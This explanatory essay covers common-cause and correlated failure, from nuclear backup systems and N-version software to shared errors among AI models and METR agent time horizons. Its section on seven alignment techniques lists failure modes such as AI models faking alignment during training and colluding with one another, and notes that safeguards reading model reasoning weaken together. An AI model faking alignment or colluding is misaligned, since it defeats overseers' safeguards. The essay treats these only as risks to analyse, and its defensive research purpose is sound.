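Joag-Dev and Proschan showed that sampling without replacement, such as choosing three steps out of five at random, produces negative association. The uncertain budget in the second row of the table does not produce negative association, since it gives the plan a 10% chance of success.

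Koike, Lin and Wang (2024) point out in *Joint mixability and notions of negative dependence* that a fixed total does not by itself ensure that steps offset one another. Suppose a firm with four possible steps tosses a coin and pays for either the first and third or the second and fourth. Funded steps succeed and unfunded steps fail. The firm always pays for two steps, but the first and third always succeed or fail together. A plan that needs only those two succeeds 50% of the time, twice the 25% obtained by treating them as independent.

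The firm might also make its funding decisions in stages, taking earlier results into account. *Single-or-Sample* (2026), a paper on fair allocation, shows that changing the allocation probabilities in this way can remove the negative dependence even between pairs. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the firm allocates its money, as well as how much it has, before treating the naive product as an upper limit.

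### Two NASA missions with one workforce

In 2022, NASA's Psyche mission to a metal-rich asteroid missed its launch window because engineers ran out of time to test the software. An independent review board found that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, had too few staff for its workload and that this contributed significantly to the missed launch. In response, NASA announced that it would delay VERITAS, a JPL mission to Venus, from December 2027 to 2031 at the earliest. The delay would let experienced staff work on missions closer to completion and free up money for Psyche.

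SpacePolicyOnline's *JPL Wins Kudos for Response to Psyche IRB Recommendations* described VERITAS as completely unrelated to Psyche. SpaceNews reported that the leader of VERITAS, Suzanne Smrekar, said the mission had been on schedule and on budget. Someone estimating its launch date from its own progress would have missed the risk from Psyche. Psyche launched in October 2023. NASA has now secured the money for VERITAS and plans to launch it in November 2032, according to El Badil's Arabic news report *NASA Sets 2032 Launch Date for VERITAS Mission to Venus* (2026).

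The supply of staff and money was not really fixed, although this case looks like a fixed budget. JPL brought more experienced people into the Psyche project, and NASA expected Psyche to need more money than the VERITAS delay would save, according to SpaceNews. The review board also found problems across the laboratory, including too few experienced staff on its flight projects. A shortage like that is a common cause that can delay many missions at once.

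How a forecaster defines the steps also affects whether the dependence between them is positive or negative. If each step is a mission launching on its original date, the dependence is positive, because both missions missed their dates and Psyche's trouble helped cause the VERITAS delay. The competition began after Psyche missed its first launch, when NASA improved Psyche's chance of launching in 2023 by giving up the 2027 date for VERITAS.

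### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risks when one feels better protected. In a 1975 study of American car safety standards for features such as seat belts, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars would drive more aggressively, and concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths overall. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper arguing that HIV researchers should move on from the concept of risk compensation, says that later work proved his results wrong.

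Some experimental evidence supports the effect. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) asked volunteers to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The volunteers did not know the experiment was about safety equipment. Those wearing helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking and sensation seeking, although a helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests. But the experiment did not measure how people cycle in traffic, or whether any extra risk taking would outweigh a helmet's protection.

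Studies of whether cyclists ride faster when wearing helmets have had mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster. It also cites a meta-analysis, a combined analysis of earlier studies, which found that helmets reduced injuries and found little evidence of harmful effects. People may therefore offset some of the benefit of a safety measure, but Peltzman's conclusion that they offset all of it is a poor default assumption.

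Even partial offsetting reduces the benefit of improving one step. In the example of the two tests, suppose a sponsor guarantees that the team passes the first one, and the team relaxes as it would after any other success. The team's chance of passing both rises from 30% to 50%. If the tests were independent, the guarantee would raise it from 36% to 60%.

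## Common-cause failure of backups and AI safeguards

Engineers add backups so that a system keeps working when one part fails. An any-suffices system, in which one working member is enough, loses much of this protection if a single event can disable several members. For example, a flood can disable two pumps in the same room, or one technician can assemble both wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and for about fifty years the nuclear industry has been estimating how often it happens. Developers who use several AI models to check one another, or several safeguards to control one model, face the same problem but have much less data.

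### The beta-factor model

Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the simplest method in 1975. He divided each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A share β, called the beta factor, comes from causes that also disable the backups, and the rest, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect only that component.

Two components can both fail in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, with probability βQ, or each component fails separately, with probability (1 − β)Q × (1 − β)Q. Adding these gives:

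P(both fail) = (1 − β)²Q² + βQ

The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the cases where both things happen, but these are negligible when Q is small.

Suppose each component fails once in a thousand attempts, and 5% of its failures come from a shared cause. Two independent components would both fail once in a million attempts. With the shared cause, both fail about 51 times in a million, and 50 of those come from the shared cause (the βQ term).

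| Number of components | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 50.9 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 50.001 in a million |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 50.000 in a million |

The first backup makes total failure about twenty times less likely, but the second reduces the remaining risk by less than 2%. Further backups cannot bring the risk below βQ. An engineer who wants a lower figure has to make the components more reliable or separate them better. Halving β to 2.5%, for example by putting the pumps in different rooms, would cut the risk for two components from 51 to 26 in a million.

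β is also close to a conditional probability. Once one component has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 5%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

### Counting shared failures at nuclear plants

Fleming's model treats every shared failure as disabling the whole group. In a group of three or more, this is often too pessimistic, because a bad batch of parts may disable two pumps and leave the third working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, therefore uses the alpha-factor model, which Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu published in 1987. The alpha factor α_k is the share of failure events that disable exactly k components in a group, so analysts can calculate it by counting:

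α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

Here m is the number of components in the group and n_k is the number of events that disabled k of them.

For example, suppose technicians test three pumps in turn, and check the other two whenever one fails. In 1,000 such events, they find one failed pump 970 times, two failed pumps 20 times and three failed pumps 10 times. The alpha factors are then 97%, 2% and 1%. If one working pump is enough, the chance that the system fails is:

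P(all three fail) = (α_1 Q)³ + (3/2)(α_1 Q)(α_2 Q) + α_3 Q

The first term covers three separate failures. The second covers a shared failure of two pumps and a separate failure of the third. Its coefficient is 3/2 because there are three possible pairs, each with a shared failure probability of α_2 Q/2. The last term covers a shared failure of all three.

If Q is 0.001, the result is about 10 in a million, nearly all of it from the last term. The beta-factor model combines both kinds of shared failure into a β of 3% and gives 30 in a million. With only two components, the models are identical and α_2 equals β.

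NRC also uses these factors to judge how serious a plant's mistake was. NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) describes an emergency diesel generator that failed to start in a monthly test because paint had jammed parts of its fuel system. NRC did not accept that the failure was a one-off, even though nobody had recently painted the other generator. Staff had failed to check that the generator worked after maintenance, and the same lapse could have disabled the other one, through paint or some other fault.

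NRC's analysts therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the second generator would have failed too. If α_2 is 5%, the chance that both fail rises from about 51 in a million before the incident to about 5% after it. The analysts keep this estimate even if the second generator passes a test. Shared failures are rare even after one component has failed, so the second generator would nearly always pass. If analysts took that as proof that it would have worked in the incident, they would leave the risk of shared failure out of almost every near miss. But NRC accepts that its factors average over many causes, so they can be too high or too low for a particular mistake.

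To get the counts, staff at Idaho National Laboratory look for failures with a shared cause in the failure reports that plant operators send to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, and in other reports on plant events. They then take an estimate based on a broad set of events and use Bayes' rule to update it with recent data on each type of component.

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the available estimates. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α_2 is 1.07%, so about one failure in ninety involves a second pump. The figure is 1.5% for failures caused by design faults, 1.9% for human errors and 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or abnormal temperatures.

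These estimates use failures from 2006 to 2020, and the laboratory planned an update with data up to 2025. The main difficulty is that shared failures have become rare. Ma and colleagues counted 164 between 1997 and 2001 but 13 between 2017 and 2020, and complete failures of a whole group fell from 25 to 2. The plants appear to have become safer, but with fewer events to count, analysts' results depend more on the starting estimate. The laboratory now recommends choosing a separate starting estimate for each type of component. This lowers the starting values for pumps and generators by 40–70% and makes those for strainers, which filter cooling water, two to three times higher.

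Even the number of past events is uncertain. The five-year totals from Ma and colleagues add up to 405 for 1997 to 2020, while NRC gives 341 for the longer period from 1989 to 2021. The two counts presumably include different events.

The formulas also treat all the components in a group as equally reliable, so analysts usually leave a backup generator of a very different design out of the group. The NRC acknowledges that this understates the risk, because the generators may still share maintenance practices and an environment. In 1998, for example, the packing that seals the pump shafts failed in both the electric and the steam-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which had similar seals.

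Some of NRC's models have overstated the risk of shared failures by treating generators at neighbouring reactors as if they were as closely linked as generators at the same reactor. A preliminary review found that only about 10% of shared failures involved similar components at different reactors, so NRC now tells analysts to multiply the shared-failure factors for such pairs by 0.1 until better estimates are ready.

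Operators have also objected that the standard factors include causes unrelated to the failure under review. The laboratory responded by estimating separate factors for five groups of causes, including design, environment and human error. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), written by employees of the industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor supplier Westinghouse, found that the data are too sparse for this. About a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper limit of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle estimate, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000.

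The coding of causes is also unreliable. The database allows only one cause per event, although many failures have several. Analysts marked the cause as unknown for about 438 single failures but only two shared ones. Wishart and colleagues suggest that this may be because analysts spend more time investigating shared failures. If so, the alpha factor for "unknown" causes is low because of how analysts investigated and recorded the failures. The NRC also advises against using the cause-specific factors in most cases.

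Extreme environmental stress had the clearest effect. When it caused a failure, the chance that it disabled both components in a pair was about 22%, roughly ten times the average for all causes. Wishart and colleagues would exclude these failures from the general average and model them as results of a specific event, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. This is the hidden-condition method from the shared-economy example. It requires estimating how often the event happens and how likely each component is to fail when it does.

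### Programs written by separate teams

Using different designs can reduce β. This is especially important for software, because identical copies of a program fail on the same inputs, so their β for programming errors is 100%. In N-version programming, separate people write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of them give. This works as well as the naive product implies only if the programs fail independently.

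John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a hypothetical antimissile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs.

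The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independence would imply about 126. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Using several programs still helped a great deal. The published failure counts imply that an average program failed about 700 times in a million. A group of three that fails when at least two of its members do would fail about 37 times in a million, averaged over all possible groups, so voting made failures about 19 times less frequent. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million, a reduction of more than 600 times.

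Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and other supporters of the method objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had not used a rigorous enough development process. Knight and Leveson themselves warned against generalising from a single program. But the experiment still showed that writing versions separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others for nearly every programmer. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. If two people write programs separately, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

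P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the naive product. It is too low unless all inputs are equally hard, in which case the variance is zero. The same formula applies to a team with an unknown success rate, with the team's skill in place of the input's difficulty.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. Multiplying the rates for two programs, as if their failures were independent, gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 100 in a million. It is 100 times higher because both programs face the same hard inputs, even though the programmers made their mistakes independently.

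Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They considered two teams that use deliberately different methods, such as different algorithms or programming languages. The inputs that are hard with method A may not be hard with method B, so each method has its own θ:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

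If the inputs that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. If methods A and B in the example each had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the programs would never fail together.

In practice, it is hard to make two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. If half of the inputs that are hard with method A were also hard with method B, both programs would fail on 50 inputs in a million. That is half the figure for two programs written with the same method, but still fifty times the naive product. In this example, joint failures would be rarer than under independence only if the two methods shared less than 1% of their hard inputs. An engineer can choose different methods, but would need extensive testing to show that they differ this much.

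### Shared mistakes among AI models

AI models from different companies are like programs written by separate teams. The companies train them separately, but largely on the same public text and for the same kinds of task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' wrong answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the first comparison, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second comparison, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

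Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The agreement could therefore come from hard questions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, as well as from similar training. The explanation matters little to someone who uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the second model misses the shared mistakes either way.

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models with the same basic architecture. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after allowing for these similarities. Replacing a checker with a better model therefore reduces its mistakes, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes may match those of the model it checks. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked a wrong answer as correct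 if it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself.

They also simulated a job market in which applicants need an interview from only one firm. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the models may agree that an applicant is a poor fit. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other 19 firms offer much less protection than 19 independent rankings would.

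Companies can choose models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write. They took pairs of responses to the same prompt and measured how much shorter the two became when compressed together. Responses that share more structure compress better together. After correcting for length and character frequency, they tested whether this measure predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

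It did on all ten, although the relationship was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models made the same mistake. They also took majority votes in groups of five models, and groups chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar accuracy. Diversity between current models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent.

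### The effective number of forecasters

Shared errors also limit what people gain by averaging several forecasts. Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the forecasters were independent, ρ would be zero and the variance would be σ²/N. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have the same variance. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the expression above gives:

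effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. The beta-factor model has a similar limit, since adding backups cannot remove the shared risk.

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation among copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies traded in a simulated prediction market on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Using 5, 20 or 40 copies made no clear difference.

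The questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, where models are especially likely to make the same mistake. Begin and colleagues note that this may have raised the correlation. The figure of 1.4 also may not apply to real forecasts, because the questions were not about future events, or to current models, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024.

The experiments also gave evidence that one cause of the correlation is the common practice of training models to favour answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so the copies became more alike partly by becoming more accurate. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between models from different developers, so ten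 such forecasters are worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro calculated that the three models were worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. At the average correlation of 0.77, the formula above gives about 1.2 for three models and about 1.3 for an unlimited number.

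The questions had already resolved, some as early as 2019, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases of this because all three models had been correct and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. This check would miss questions whose answers were in the training data of only one or two models.

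A more serious problem is that Spiro measured error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from each model's probability. Both errors in a pair therefore include the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people chose probabilities at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half of the events happen, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, about the same as Spiro found for the models. Spiro compares his results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but this comparison is fair only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

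The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models gave probabilities that were, on average, 7 to 14 percentage points too high. Averaging their probabilities would not remove this bias. The study by Begin and colleagues avoids the measurement problem because it records only whether each answer was right or wrong, and two agents who guessed at random would have uncorrelated errors.

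The effective number is useful for averages, but not for estimating the chance that every model fails at once. It depends only on correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often a whole group succeeds or fails together, as the example of the uncertain budget showed. Someone who needs at least one of ten models to notice a dangerous action should measure how often all ten miss it.

### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

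AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards in case some fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend, would fail under the same conditions. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, they would all fail in 10% of cases. Even with a β of 5%, they would all fail in about 0.5% of cases.

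Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven conditions that could make them fail, which they call failure modes. They used published research and their own reasoning, not an experiment, to judge which failure modes threaten which techniques.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for responses that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model supplies the ratings, based on written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

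The other four would require larger changes or work differently. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and change those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined results and repeat the process.

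The table gives the judgments from Dung and Mai's own summary table.

| Failure mode | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
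| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three techniques that are easy to adopt share five failure modes, and two of them are also vulnerable to collusion. Using all three together may therefore give much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the techniques' shared training process and their reliance on feedback about a model's work.

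Debate and representation engineering share far fewer failure modes. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model, or that it can be added cheaply to current training.

Dung and Mai's text and table disagree in two places. The table marks neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode for iterated amplification, but the text says that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The table also marks the effect of extreme or sudden progress on Scientist AI as unclear, while the text calls such progress a failure mode.

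These differences affect Dung and Mai's conclusion that Scientist AI and iterated amplification are promising because they have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes, twice as many as representation engineering, and Scientist AI has two and one unclear case. Both would also remain expensive, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop them than private companies.

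Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain, and say that neither list is complete. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and governance controls, which may fail under different conditions. They do not estimate in their table how likely each condition is, or how often a technique would fail under that condition. Two techniques with the same failure mode could therefore fail almost independently if the shared condition is very unlikely or has little effect on either.

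A hypothetical example shows why these missing numbers matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models generalise dangerously from alignment training. If they do, each of three safeguards has a 50% chance of failing; if they do not, each has a 2% chance. In either case, the safeguards fail independently of one another. Each safeguard's overall chance of failure is 6.8%, and multiplying that figure for all three gives a 0.03% chance that they all fail. The actual chance is 1.25%, about forty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where models generalise dangerously.

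Halving the 2% failure rate would make almost no difference to that result. If a fourth safeguard with the same weakness were added, the chance that all four fail would drop to 0.63%. If the fourth safeguard did not depend on how models generalise, the chance would drop to 0.25%, even if that safeguard failed 20% of the time. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as existing safeguards.

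A single change in how models work can also weaken several safeguards at once. For example, if models wrote down less of their reasoning, every safeguard that depends on reading it would become less reliable.

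## Success rates of AI agents on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code or opening web pages, and reading the results. Researchers can give the same agent the same task many times, or put the same steps into a short task and a long one. Agents are therefore a rare case where people can measure how success over many steps depends on success at each step.

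Estimates usually start from the naive product, which multiplies the success rates of the individual steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n. This chance falls below 50% at 69 steps and is 13% at 200. At 98% per step, it falls below 50% at 35 steps. The calculation assumes that steps are independent, that the success rate per step is the same in long and short tasks, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. There is now evidence against each assumption.

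### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR usually runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to its success rates at different task lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a skilled person would need, and agents usually work several times faster.

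A long task, in METR's sense, is one that can't easily be split into separate parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex program can count as a single task of many hours when each repair reveals a new problem.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

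These figures apply to tasks with checkable answers. The update also included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on some of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster whose plan includes both kinds of work therefore cannot use one horizon for the whole plan.

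The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. In the version of the task suite that METR used before November, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the recorded times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than the success rate it implies for any particular task.

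### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to other success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate. This is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. The 50% horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

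chance of completing a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

If we apply the naive product to minutes instead of steps, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would therefore complete 80% of 13-hour tasks and 99% of tasks lasting about 35 minutes.

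Ord's rule fitted the early data fairly well. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of the third predicted by the rule, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. He presented the rule as a rough regularity in one set of tasks and wanted a formal comparison with other curves.

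People did better on long tasks than the rule implies. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of squaring it. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but noted that the graph combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

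### Declining hazards or unequal tasks

Later analyses found a similar pattern for AI agents. They used the Weibull curve, a standard formula in survival analysis:

chance of completing a task of length t = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and seems to fall as the task goes on if κ is less than 1. Fergus Hamilton estimated in January 2026 that κ was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. With κ at 0.6, doubling the length of a task reduces a 50% success rate to 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. In February, Ord accepted that the hazards of AI agents probably decline as a task goes on.

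Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves do not support this conclusion, because the short and long tasks are different tasks, and some may be harder per minute than others. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can look like a declining hazard. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, whatever their length. It then completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Its results depend entirely on which kind of task it gets, but someone who looked only at these averages might conclude that an agent that survives the first hour never fails in the second.

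The same thing happens if each task has a constant hazard but the hazard varies between tasks. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution, so that they are mostly low and rarely very high, the average success rate across tasks is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is again the 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Success rate if all tasks have the same hazard | Success rate if hazards vary between tasks |
|---|---|---|
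| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 33% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% |
| Eight times as long | 0.4% | 11% |

This is the hidden-condition model from the shared-economy example, with task difficulty in place of the state of the economy. Most of the agent's successes on very long tasks come from tasks with unusually low hazards, so the average success rate falls slowly even though no task becomes safer as it goes on.

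The formula also puts the 80% horizon at exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is a special case of the curve METR fits:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Zhao proved that a mixture of constant hazards could produce this curve exactly whenever β is 1 or less. The same mixture could produce a Weibull curve when κ is 1 or less. Hazards that rise during each task could also produce these curves, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. So even a perfectly measured curve of this kind could not show whether hazards rise, fall or stay constant within a task.

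The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. Zhao's fit to METR's data gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and a β of about 0.6. That fit puts the model's 80% horizon at about 68 minutes, while Ord's original rule would put it at more than three and a half hours.

An "80% horizon" is ambiguous when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. It can mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a random task of that length. Moss (2026) drew this distinction in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. According to Zhao, switching between the two definitions changes the 80% horizon in Moss's model by about a factor of ten. A planner who does not know how hard a step will be needs the success rate for a random task.

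### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs of the same tasks can show whether the tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. In the example where half the tasks are easy and half impossible, a single run also succeeds 50% of the time, but two runs of the same task both succeed 50% of the time, because the first success shows that the task is one of the easy ones.

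The real data lie between these extremes. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

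*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzes repeated runs by 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For 83% of the pairings of a model with a task, either every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the model and the length of the task, the figure would be about 60%. Even 60% is high because many tasks are much shorter or much longer than a model's time horizon, so its runs would nearly always agree anyway.

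Anyone who plans to use an agent repeatedly on the same task needs to know how its success rate varies between tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%. If a firm picks one of these tasks at random and needs the agent to do it correctly three weeks in a row, the chance of success is 37.5%, compared with 12.5% from multiplying the overall rate by itself for three attempts. If the firm instead lets the agent try three times and needs only one success, the chance is 62.5%, not the 87.5% expected from independent attempts, because retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent cannot do.

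Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Zhao used repeated runs to test whether hazards change within a task. If a task's hazard is constant, completing a one-hour version twice is as hard as completing a two-hour version once. When hazards differ between tasks, this still holds on average if the mix of hazards is the same at every length. The rate at which two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should then equal the success rate of a single run of a two-hour task. If hazards fall within a task, two first hours are riskier than a first hour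 and a second, so a single run with the same success rate would be longer than two hours; if hazards rise, it would be shorter.

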